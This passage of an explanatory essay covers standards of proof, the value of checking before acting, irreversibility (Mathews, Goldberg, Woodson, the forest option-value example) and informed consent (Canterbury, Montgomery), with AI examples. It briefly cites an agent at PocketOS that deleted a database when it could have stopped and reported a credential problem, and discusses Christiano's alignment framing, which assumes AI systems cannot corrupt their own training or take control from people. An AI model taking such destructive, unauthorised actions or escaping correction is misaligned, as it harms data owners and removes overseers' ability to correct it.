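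DeKay concluded that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is aiming for a particular ratio of errors. To hit a target ratio, a court would have to change its threshold whenever prosecutors brought a different mix of cases, so one defendant's verdict would depend on the evidence against other defendants. Similarly, if an agency adjusted its benefits model to reach a chosen ratio between its two kinds of error, the decision on one applicant would depend on the evidence about others.

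An auditor therefore cannot tell from a count of errors whether an agency respected its threshold. The auditor learns more by checking whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the workers given a 90% probability of recovery have recovered. If only 70% of them have, the agency will end benefits on much weaker grounds than its threshold implies, and adjusting the cost figures will not reveal the problem.

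### When the standard changes what people do

The formula treats the cases in front of the decision-maker as given. Kaplow's main objection is that the standard of proof affects which cases arise. A lower standard makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, which deters some of them. It also makes punishment more likely for people who do nothing wrong, some of whom will give up useful activities to avoid the risk. A doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict, for example, may turn away high-risk patients.

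According to Kaplow, the best standard of proof depends on how many harmful acts a small change in it would deter, how many harmless acts it would discourage, and how much society gains or loses from each. These quantities have almost nothing to do with whether a particular defendant is probably guilty. A court should accept fairly weak evidence when the harm is extreme and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, but demand very strong evidence when the harm is slight and hard to deter and many harmless people might be discouraged.

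A stricter standard can even increase the number of wrongful convictions. If police investigate 1,000 crimes a year and 2% of investigations end with the conviction of an innocent person, the courts convict 20 innocent people. A stricter standard might reduce the rate to 1.5%, but if criminals then have less to fear and the number of crimes investigated rises to 1,600, the courts will convict 24 innocent people. Kaplow presents this as plausible but does not estimate how often it happens. He also accepts that the data needed to set an optimal standard are not readily available, so the theory is easier to use for criticizing a standard than for setting one.

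The objection is much weaker when a decision concerns future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a drug. Kaplow says the decision-maker should then weigh the harms and benefits of each outcome together with their probabilities, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. Deleting a database and ending a benefit because a worker has recovered are mostly such decisions, so the formula suits them reasonably well.

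A low threshold for accusing claimants of fraud may deter false claims, but it may also stop eligible people from applying because they fear being wrongly accused. Those people never appear in the agency's files, so an agency that sets its threshold using only the errors it can find among its own decisions will leave them out.

### Whether graver accusations need more proof

Criminal courts officially apply the same standard of proof to stealing a chocolate bar and to murder. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, asks whether they should. Under the formula, a single standard is right only if the ratio between the two costs is the same for every crime, which Ross thinks would be a great coincidence.

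The civil standard raises a similar question, since Ross notes that courts apply it both to overgrown hedges and to the removal of children from their families. A fixed standard is easier to defend here because wrongly removing a child and wrongly leaving one with a violent parent both do far more harm than an error in either direction about a hedge. If both harms grow by a similar factor, the threshold does not change.

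For crime, the formula can lead to the disturbing result that the worst crimes may need less proof. Laudan, a philosopher of law, argued that many violent offenders reoffend, so each wrongful acquittal exposes other people to serious harm. Lillquist pointed to terrorism. Because the law caps punishment, the harm to an innocent person who is convicted has a limit, while the harm a released attacker might do can keep growing. If the harm of wrongly convicting a suspected terrorist is set at 100 and the harm of wrongly acquitting one at 80, the threshold is 0.56, far below the 0.91 that Blackstone's ratio would require for a thief. Others have proposed a lower standard for sexual offences, where convictions are rare, in the hope of deterring more of these offences.

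*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) describes the general case in terms of two risks to an innocent person: being falsely convicted of a serious crime, and becoming the victim of someone whom a court falsely acquitted. A very high standard of proof reduces the first risk but increases the second. The size of that increase depends on how often acquitted offenders commit further crimes, and Ross notes that Laudan's reading of those statistics has attracted forceful criticism.

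Ross rejects a lower standard even if the statistics are right. When a court convicts someone, it tells the community that the question is settled and that people may blame the person. The evidence must therefore be strong enough for a reasonable observer to believe in the person's guilt, and this sets a minimum for every crime. Above the minimum, the standard should rise with the severity of the punishment. The danger of releasing a guilty person should never lower the standard, because learning that an offence is dangerous does not make a suspect any more blameworthy. That danger may justify precautions that do not depend on a belief in guilt, such as refusing someone a sensitive job.

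There is some evidence that juries already behave roughly as Ross recommends. Ross cites a study by Bindler and Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 historical cases, in which conviction rates for the same crimes rose markedly after the death penalty and transportation to penal colonies were abolished. Jurors may have required less proof once the punishment was milder, though Ross acknowledges that earlier juries may instead have been acquitting people in protest at harsh sentences. Teichman (2018) describes another route to a flexible standard, in which legislatures create special offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter punishments, so defendants whose guilt is less certain receive less than the full penalty.

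Ross's minimum depends on blame, so it does not extend to every high-stakes decision. A bank that holds a suspicious payment for an hour while it phones the customer is taking a precaution, and can reasonably act on a 10% probability of fraud. If the bank closes the account and reports the customer as a fraudster, it is making an accusation, and it should not need less proof because fraud losses could be large. The bank therefore cannot use one fraud score with one threshold for both decisions.

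### Whether stakes should affect belief

Some philosophers argue that the costs of error affect what a person should accept as true, as well as when to act. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, observed that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

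Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities for other people to act on. The same finding may inform many decisions in which errors would do different amounts of harm, so no single level of evidence suits all of them. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the claim that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for that claim was good enough.

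Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, strengthened the case by looking at decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides before anyone can calculate a probability. Counting them as tumours makes it more likely that regulators will restrict a harmless chemical, while not counting them makes it more likely that regulators will permit a dangerous one.

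The main worry about this view is that it invites wishful thinking, since a company might cite the cost of regulation as a reason to find its product safe. Douglas later answered, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may influence how much evidence is enough but may never replace it. This rule is workable in principle, but an outsider would often struggle to tell whether a scientist had used values to decide how much evidence was enough or as a substitute for evidence.

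Pragmatic encroachment, a related view in the theory of knowledge, holds that practical stakes can affect whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge. Moral encroachment makes the same claim about moral stakes. In an example adapted from Ross, a host may have good enough evidence that a dish contains no nuts when serving most guests, but not when serving one with a fatal allergy. Critics, known as purists, answer that the host's evidence is the same in both cases. They say the stakes change only whether it is sensible to serve the dish, which the ordinary threshold formula already explains.

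In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) apply encroachment to AI systems. They treat a system's prediction about a person as a belief, or at least something like one, and suggest that it should need more evidence when more is at stake. In their example, a medical program reviews a patient's symptoms, gives a 75% chance of flu, and gathers no more evidence. When another test suggests a 75% chance of prostate cancer, the program should request a scan and a biopsy before finalizing that figure, because a mistake would be much more serious. They also argue that a program that makes life-or-death treatment decisions alone needs stronger evidence than one that assists doctors.

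Ordering extra tests is sensible with or without encroachment. A purist would also order the scan and biopsy, because their results could change the treatment. Higher stakes should not simply make a system slower to say "cancer", because missing a cancer is also a grave error. For a decision such as whether to refer a patient, the right confidence threshold may be very low.

Jeffrey's division of labour is the better starting point for designing AI systems. The model should report an unadjusted probability, and whoever is responsible for the decision should set the threshold. If a model lowers its stated probability of cancer because a false alarm would be distressing, a doctor whose threshold already allows for that distress will count it twice. An insurer or researcher using the same number would inherit someone else's judgement about how harmful each error is. Jellema raises the same question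 about experts who assess the risk of future crime, and whose tools may contain assumptions about the harm of errors that a court should be making.

Douglas's argument implies that this division can't be completely clean. The people who label a diagnostic model's training scans have to decide how to label the borderline ones. If they label doubtful scans as cancer, the model will report higher probabilities, and nobody who sees only its output will know why. A justification for a high-stakes use should therefore state both the threshold and how the developers treated borderline cases.

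### When the odds are not enough

Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert and the organisers can show 750 of them got in without paying. They sue one audience member chosen at random. The probability that this person did not pay is 75%, well above the 50% that a civil case requires. Yet almost everyone thinks the organisers should lose. Philosophers have discussed versions of this puzzle since the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such "naked" statistical evidence as a key challenge to treating proof as a matter of probability.

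The puzzle remains even if the threshold is raised. If 990 of the 1,000 had not paid, the probability that any given person had not paid would be 99%, but it would still seem wrong to blame that person without knowing anything else. Ross compares this with a lottery ticket. Before the result is announced, the holder can be almost certain of having lost, but will still keep the ticket until then. According to Ross, such statistics justify a high degree of confidence but not the outright belief that blame requires.

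Cheng's (2013) *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* offers a solution that keeps probability. It proposes that a civil court ask which side's explanation the evidence favours, instead of whether a single probability exceeds 0.5. The proportion of people who did not pay would be the same whether or not this person had paid, so it favours neither side. A witness's report of seeing the person climb a fence would favour the claim that they did not pay, because such a report would be much less likely if they had paid.

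Another objection to relying on the proportion alone is practical. The organisers could use the same evidence to sue all 1,000 people, and the 250 who had paid would lose along with the rest. Buying a ticket would protect nobody, so people would have one less reason to buy one. This is a very simple example of Kaplow's concern about incentives.

AI predictions often rest on evidence of this kind. Ma and Valton discuss COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend using features such as whether family members have been in prison. It gave an 8 to a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted another. A relative's imprisonment may correlate with reoffending, but a defendant has no control over it. Ma and Valton disagree about whether such a score wrongs the woman even if nobody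 acts on it, but they agree that an unjust sentence based on it would wrong her.

Banning statistical evidence from serious decisions would be too strict, because it would also rule out medical tests, which are interpreted using results from other people. Unlike a purely group-based statistic, however, a test result depends on the patient's own condition. A benefits model might report that 85% of workers with a certain age, occupation and diagnosis recover within two years. That exceeds the threshold of 0.83, but the figure would be the same for a worker who was still too ill to get out of bed. Before the agency ends a worker's benefits, it should have at least one piece of evidence, such as a recent examination, that would probably have come out differently if the worker had not recovered. A spam filter doesn't need this kind of evidence, because a mistake does little harm and the owner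 can check the spam folder.

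## How much checking a decision deserves, and what irreversibility adds

A confidence threshold is a way to decide using the evidence already in the file. Usually an official could also look for more evidence first. How much effort that search deserves depends on the absolute size of the losses.

### What a check is worth

In the benefit example, wrongly ending a payment causes a loss of 10 units and wrongly continuing it causes a loss of 2, so the threshold for ending it is 0.83. Suppose that, based on the file, the probability that the worker is no longer eligible is 0.85. Ending the benefit has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and continuing it has an expected loss of 0.85 × 2 = 1.7, so the agency should end it. A check that always revealed the truth would remove the expected loss of 1.5, so the agency should be willing to spend up to 1.5 units on it. If both losses were 100 times larger,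 the threshold would still be 0.83, but the check would be worth 150.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose a medical examination gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the worker has recovered. If the doctor finds that the worker has recovered, the probability of recovery rises to 0.98 and the agency ends the benefit. If the doctor finds a continuing disability, it falls to 0.39 and the agency keeps paying. The expected loss drops from 1.5 to 0.32, so the examination is worth 1.18.

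The same examination would be worth nothing if the probability that the disability had ended were already 0.99 based on the file, because a finding of continuing disability would lower it only to 0.92 and the agency would still end the benefit. Checks are most valuable for cases near the threshold, so requiring the same examination for every file wastes effort on the clear ones.

If the examination costs 0.5 units, it is worth ordering when the probability of recovery is between about 0.54 and 0.92. If both error costs are 100 times larger and the examination costs the same, the range widens to 0.36–0.98. Officials then need further evidence in many more cases before they decide, so higher stakes can raise the explanation standard without moving the threshold.

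The table uses the invented costs from the previous section and assumes a probability of 0.85 that acting is right:

| Decision | Cost of wrongly acting | Cost of wrongly not acting | Better choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an email | 0.05 | 0.01 | Hide it | 0.0075 |
| End a disability benefit | 10 | 2 | End it | 1.5 |
| End the benefit, with both costs 100 times larger | 1,000 | 200 | End it | 150 |
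| Delete a database that seems unused | 10,000 | 1 | Keep it | 0.85 |

The figure for the database is low because the owner can avoid the loss of 10,000 without checking anything, by keeping the database, which risks only some storage costs. A large possible loss justifies a lot of checking only when every available choice has a large expected loss. When there is a safe alternative that loses little, an agent should take it. The agent at PocketOS could have stopped and reported the problem with its login credential.

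### How much evidence extra confidence takes

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. An investigator compares two hypotheses, such as "this worker has recovered" and "this worker is still disabled". For each new finding, the investigator works out how many times more probable it is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and multiplies a running total by that ratio. The investigator accepts the first hypothesis if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts the second if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise collects another finding.

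Starting from even odds, the total is the odds that the first hypothesis is true. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. Findings multiply the odds, so their effects on the logarithm of the odds add up, which makes that logarithm a natural measure of how much evidence someone has. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, and the natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9. A confidence of 0.999 therefore requires only about three times as much evidence as a confidence of 0.9, though it makes an error 100 times less likely.

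The medical report from the previous section multiplies the odds of recovery by ten, so three such reports raise even odds to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. In a group where only one worker in ten has recovered, the official would need a fourth report to reach 99.9%.

The same pattern holds for weaker evidence, although some findings will support the wrong hypothesis. If each finding is right two times out of three, an investigator needs about 11 findings on average to reach a probability of at least 0.9 for one of the two hypotheses, and about 30 to reach 0.999.

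The calculation that makes very high standards look practical assumes that the findings are independent. Three doctors who read the same unclear scan may all make the same mistake, in which case the second and third reports add little. The same problem arises when a developer has a language model check its own answer several times. For a serious decision, an explanation standard should therefore cover where each piece of evidence came from as well as how many pieces there are. Wald's arithmetic also concerns the choice between two hypotheses about one case, and showing that a system almost never fails takes far more testing.

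### When a hearing is worth its cost

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court named three factors for deciding when the Constitution requires an extra safeguard: the private interest that the decision affects, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

This is close to a calculation of the value of information. A safeguard is worth having when

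reduction in the chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a hearing costs 0.3 units per case, including benefits paid while the worker waits. If it reduces the chance of a wrongful termination from 15% to 10%, it saves 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units and is worth holding. A reduction to only 13% would save 0.2 units, which is less than the hearing costs. The Court gave no such numbers and said the question involved more than weighing administrative burdens against one group's interests. It also gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair. But it accepted that at some point the cost of another safeguard may outweigh its benefit.

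Much of the opinion concerns how many errors a hearing would prevent. The Court thought it would prevent few, because the decision usually depended on doctors' written reports about patients they had examined, and the honesty of witnesses seldom mattered. Workers could also read the whole file, and the agency gave them its reasons and a summary of its evidence before stopping payments. The agency told Eldridge by letter that his diabetes was under control and that his back no longer seriously restricted him. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. A bare notice of termination would not have given him such specific claims to dispute.

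The Court was less convincing about the evidence of mistakes. It discounted the high reversal rate on appeal partly because workers could submit new evidence, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination. The new evidence makes the reversal rate a poor measure of how carefully officials had read the original file, but it also suggests that the files were often incomplete. An examination before payments stopped might have prevented more errors than a hearing, perhaps at a lower cost.

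Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute the other way. New York City residents on welfare challenged how the city ended their payments. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with them. The city then sent a letter with its reasons and gave the recipient seven days to ask a higher official to review the case. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person or question witnesses. A full hearing was available only after payments had stopped, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

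The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before stopping welfare payments. Recipients had no other resources, so stopping the payments could deprive an eligible person "of the very means by which to live while he waits". A person searching for food and rent would also find it harder to fight the decision. State rules called for a later hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but officials conceded that they did not meet these limits.

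In Eldridge's case, by contrast, the Court assumed that disabled workers would usually have something else to live on. This judgement about the typical recipient fitted Eldridge badly. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. It can be reasonable to set a general procedure by category, but doing so can seriously underrate the stakes for one person. An agency could reduce this problem cheaply by asking people whether they have another income before it stops paying them.

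Both procedures gave people reasons before the payments ended, so the cases differ over how people could contest them. In *Goldberg*, the Court found that most welfare recipients could not write effectively or pay for help, and that written statements were a poor way to settle whether someone was telling the truth. It therefore required an impartial decision-maker, a chance to speak and to question witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. It did not require a full trial or a comprehensive written opinion. The official had only to state the reasons and the evidence relied on, because a more thorough hearing could follow. Automated decisions could be handled the same way, with short, checkable reasons before the action and a complete record for anyone who appeals.

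Justice Black objected in *Goldberg* that a balancing test gives no indication of "what tomorrow's balance will be". The result in Eldridge's case partly supports him. An agency that uses such a test should publish its estimate of each factor, just as it should publish the costs behind a threshold.

### What a good appeal changes

So far the loss from a wrongful termination has been 10 units, which assumes that nobody can correct it. Suppose instead that 60% of wrongly terminated workers win an appeal that recovers 9 of those units. The expected recovery is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 units, which leaves an average loss of 4.6. The threshold falls from 0.83 to 4.6/(4.6 + 2), or 0.70. At a probability of 0.85, the value of a perfect check before the decision falls from 1.5 units to 0.69. A reliable appeal therefore justifies acting on less evidence and checking less beforehand.

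The 60% success rate has to account for everything that can go wrong with an appeal, including workers never filing one. If the notice is so obscure that only 20% of wrongly terminated workers succeed, the average cost rises to 8.2 and the threshold to 0.80. How reversible the decision is therefore depends partly on how well it is explained. An agency that wants to rely on appeals should show how often people with good cases win, because a right to appeal that hardly anyone can use undoes little of the loss.

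Money that the agency pays out by mistake may be recoverable too. If the agency expected to recover half of a wrongful payment, the cost of wrongly continuing would fall from 2 to 1, and with the better appeal the threshold would go back up to 0.82. In *Goldberg*, however, the U.S. Supreme Court thought the state probably could not recover such payments, because the recipients would have nothing the state could collect. Neither error was fully reversible, but the Court still required a hearing because wrongly ending a recipient's benefits was much worse than wrongly continuing them.

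### Waiting in order to learn

An irreversible action also removes the chance to use information that arrives later. Two 1974 papers, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry, showed how to value keeping that chance. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming but could not then restore.

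Suppose farming is worth 60 in each of two periods. The standing forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is worth 160 if it contains valuable genetic material and 20 if it does not, and the two are equally likely. The owner will know which by the start of the second period.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Clear now | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| Preserve for good | 20 + (160 + 20)/2 = 110 |
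| Wait, then choose | 20 + (160 + 60)/2 = 130 |

Clearing the forest is better than preserving it permanently, but waiting is better than either, because the owner can then keep the forest if it is valuable and farm the land if it is not. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment. Here that commitment is clearing, and the gain is 10. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) describes quasi-option value as the value of information to someone who has left the forest standing. That is 20, the difference between waiting and preserving the forest permanently.

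*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applies similar reasoning to business investment, arguing that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of what the firm would learn. Waiting costs the forest's owner 40 in the first period, because farming would have earned 60 instead of 20. In the second period, waiting brings an expected gain of 50, because there is an even chance of having a forest worth 160 instead of a farm worth 60.

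The advantage of waiting disappears if the owner will learn nothing. Waiting is then worth 110, the same as permanent preservation, so the owner should clear now. The advantage also disappears if the forest can be restored at no cost. The owner could farm first, earning 60, and restore the forest if it proved valuable, for an expected total of 170.

An AI agent that postpones a deletion for a day gains nothing unless someone uses that day to find out whether the data matter. A justification for delay should include what information is expected and who will look for it. A period for undoing deletions, like Railway's 48 hours, is often better than a delay beforehand, because the user gets the result immediately and an owner who misses the data can still restore them.

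Waiting is not always the right response to irreversibility, even when there is something to learn. The 1974 results concerned fairly simple decisions, such as whether to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

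Few studies have measured how large the effect is in practice. In one study of Costa Rican forests, described by the OECD, uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, by contrast, the cost of giving up the chance to learn was more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. These results are too few and too different to support a standard mark-up for irreversible decisions. A mark-up could also double-count the value of waiting, which is already included in an analysis that compares acting now with waiting.

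### When waiting is also irreversible

The forest's owner could safely wait because the chance to farm remained open. Suppose an investor will pay for the farm only if the owner agrees today. Waiting then means preserving the forest permanently, which is worth 110, and clearing now is the better choice.

Climate policy has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait for better science. But the climate keeps warming during the wait, and much of the resulting damage may also be permanent. The OECD concludes that an analysis must include both kinds of irreversibility, and adds that nobody knows the probabilities of the worst outcomes.

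*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle for irreversible harm, under which people pay a premium to "freeze the status quo" while they gather information. This is much easier to apply to a database, which stays the same if nobody touches it, than to a patient having a stroke, who may get worse while the doctor waits for another scan. An AI system that defers to a human in such a case has still made a choice with consequences. If nobody is available to answer, it may do more harm than one that acts on imperfect evidence. Anyone who proposes a delay should have to estimate what will be lost during it.

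### Losses that differ in kind

Because time passes, every loss is irreversible in some sense. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, distinguishes two more useful meanings. One is the loss of flexibility, as when the owner clears the forest. The other is the loss of something different in kind from anything that might replace it.

American death-penalty law relies on the second meaning. North Carolina had made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). In the lead opinion, three justices reasoned that death, because it is final, differs more from life imprisonment than a 100-year sentence differs from one of a year or two. They concluded that deciding death is the right punishment in a specific case therefore requires greater reliability.

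The justices responded by requiring the person choosing the sentence to consider the defendant's character and record and the circumstances of the offence. They did not raise the standard of proof for guilt. North Carolina had treated everyone convicted of the crime as part of a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". As an explanation standard, the ruling demanded greater depth and evidence about the individual. Being certain that a defendant belonged in a category was not enough to justify the sentence.

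They also doubted that the automatic rule had made sentencing more consistent. Under earlier laws of this kind, juries had often refused to convict clearly guilty defendants because they did not want them executed. Juries still decided who would live, but without stated criteria, and no court could review their reasons. A rigid rule for an AI system could have a similar effect if staff learn to change the data they enter whenever they dislike the result.

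Capital punishment also removes flexibility, because new evidence can free a prisoner but cannot help someone who has been executed. A probability threshold could account for that by weighting wrongful executions very heavily. But it would not lead to the requirement to consider each person individually, which the justices based on respect for human dignity.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

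Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), divides the alignment problem by whether errors can be corrected. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small group of decisions matters little. Developers then need to care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes them to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly for a while on unfamiliar cases, but retraining will correct it before the losses become serious. The high-stakes part concerns catastrophes that would happen before anyone could correct the system.

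Christiano gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions a system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's excess loss, meaning its total loss minus that of an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T, so that the average excess per decision shrinks as T grows. If ρ is 1 and k is 100, the limit on that average is about 1 after 10,000 decisions but only 0.1 after a million, ignoring a constant factor. Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for some simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but does not have a proof.

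The product ρ × k is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, so a system that makes individually minor decisions can still be high-stakes if the correction comes late. A spam filter that its developers retrain every day fits the low-stakes description fairly well. A benefits system might not, even if every worker can appeal. If the agency ends 1,000 benefits a month and the first appeals take a year, it will have decided about 12,000 cases before it learns of a flaw. An agent that can delete a company's only database does not fit the description, because a single command can destroy data that retraining the agent will not bring back.

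The definition also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people. Developers therefore can't call a system low-stakes only because each of its outputs looks minor. They need evidence that they could still retrain it or shut it down after it began to behave badly.

Christiano warns that the overall result can be very bad even when these conditions hold. A situation can get worse in thousands of small steps, and if people do not understand what the system is doing in any of them, they may never correct errors they could have fixed.

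## What patients must be told before they consent

How much a doctor must explain before a patient consents to treatment depends on what could go wrong and how much it would matter to the patient. Informed consent is therefore an explanation standard that already rises with the stakes.

### When a small risk matters

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had spinal surgery for pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that roughly 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he lost the use of his legs. He still needed crutches nine years later. Spence testified that warning patients of the risk was bad practice because it might put them off surgery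 they needed.

The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. A federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ordered a new trial in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), and its opinion became a classic statement of the materiality test. Under this test, a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. The doctor must also describe any alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment. The doctor need not list every remote risk, or common risks most people already know about, such as infection.

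The significance of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a patient values relief from back pain at 5 units and paralysis would be a loss of 1,000. A 1% risk of paralysis is an expected loss of 10, which is enough to make the operation a bad choice. A 1% risk of a scar, if the scar would be a loss of 10, is an expected loss of only 0.1, and few people would decide differently because of it.

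The duty to disclose covers more than the facts that could change a patient's choice, which are the only facts a value-of-information calculation counts. A patient may consider a risk significant and still go ahead with the treatment. But the D.C. Circuit held that a patient can be compensated only if the undisclosed risk caused actual harm and a prudent person who knew of it would have declined the treatment.

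The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test much later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, whose shoulders may be too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. This emergency, shoulder dystocia, occurs in 9–10% of births to diabetic mothers. In such cases the risk of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and the risk that a trapped umbilical cord will cause cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%. If both figures apply only once the shoulders are stuck, as the judgment's wording suggests, the chances before labour begins are about 1 in 5,000 for nerve damage and less than 1 in 10,000 for cerebral palsy or death.

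Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia. She thought a serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and said that if she warned diabetic women, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she did not think was in mothers' interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes. He has cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

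The Scottish courts considered the tiny chance of a grave injury and ruled against Montgomery. The UK Supreme Court ruled for her because she needed to know about the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia itself. Even when the baby is unharmed, the mother may face frightening emergency procedures, and 11% of mothers have heavy bleeding afterwards. The courts had the same figures but disagreed about which event to count. A developer could exploit the same ambiguity by reporting that a diagnostic program's mistakes very rarely kill anyone, without reporting how often it makes mistakes.

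The Court also held that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it depends on the patient's life, the benefits they hope for and the alternatives. A doctor who knows, or should know, that a particular patient would care about a risk must disclose it, even if most patients would not care. The Court took this requirement from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other.

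### Who decides what is worth telling

Under the older, professional test, a doctor had to disclose what other doctors customarily disclosed. In Britain, a doctor could stay silent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. Montgomery lost in the lower courts largely because expert witnesses supported McLellan.

The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had settled customs about disclosure. It suspected that witnesses would present their own opinions as the custom, and that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of silence. The UK Supreme Court reasoned that identifying an operation's risks takes medical expertise but deciding whether the patient should hear about them does not, and that the professional test had combined the two questions. Leaving the second question to doctors would mean approving differences in disclosure that reflect only how much respect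 each doctor has for patients.

Both courts allowed exceptions for emergencies and for cases where the information would seriously harm the patient. Neither court let a doctor stay silent because the patient might refuse. Under *Canterbury*, the doctor must produce evidence for an exception, partly because the doctor usually holds it. The same reasoning would apply to a company that wants to keep a model's error rates secret by arguing that users would misunderstand them.

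The professional test still applies to part of what doctors must discuss. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned how far doctors must discuss treatments they are not recommending. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* explains that professional practice determines which alternatives are reasonable and therefore need discussing. Patients can choose freely among these alternatives but have less control over which ones are included. If doctors begin to draw up the list with AI, an omission could affect a patient's choice as much as an undisclosed risk would, and be harder to notice.

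### Whether riskier choices demand more of the patient

Consent counts only if the patient has decision-making capacity, which roughly means being able to understand the information, see how it applies to them and use it to decide. In a much-quoted English judgment, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required". Drane, a bioethicist, turned this idea into a sliding scale in 1985. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, describe its three levels:

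| Decision | What the patient must show |
|---|---|
| Accepting a safe treatment with large benefits | Awareness of the situation, and agreement |
| Choosing when the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or there are real alternatives | Understanding of the risks and outcomes of each option |
| Making a choice that seems irrational and threatens life | Reasons that connect the medical issues with the patient's own values |

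At the top level, the patient must also meet an explanation standard. Buchanan and Brock, who defended a similar view in more detail, accepted that a patient might be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it, because consenting to a low-risk, life-saving procedure requires little competence and refusing it requires a great deal.

Culver and Gert find Drane's scale incoherent. They imagine a depressed patient, himself a doctor, who refuses treatment for a somewhat disabling condition and understands the options as well as the people treating him do. On Drane's scale he is competent. If the condition then becomes life-threatening, he could accept treatment with minimal understanding, but to refuse it he must give reasons that others find plausible, even though nothing about his mind has changed. Culver and Gert argue that the scale disguises a judgement about the decision as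 a judgement about the person. They would instead say openly that doctors may sometimes override a competent patient's refusal when it would lead to death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody.

Scholars still disagree about whether riskier decisions should require more decision-making ability. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications. Of these, 22 supported requiring more ability for riskier decisions, 12 supported requiring only better evidence of ability, and seven supported neither. The disagreement is partly about how to define competence. All nine publications that defined it purely by a person's mental abilities rejected requiring more ability for riskier decisions, while 16 of the 17 that let outside circumstances count accepted it.

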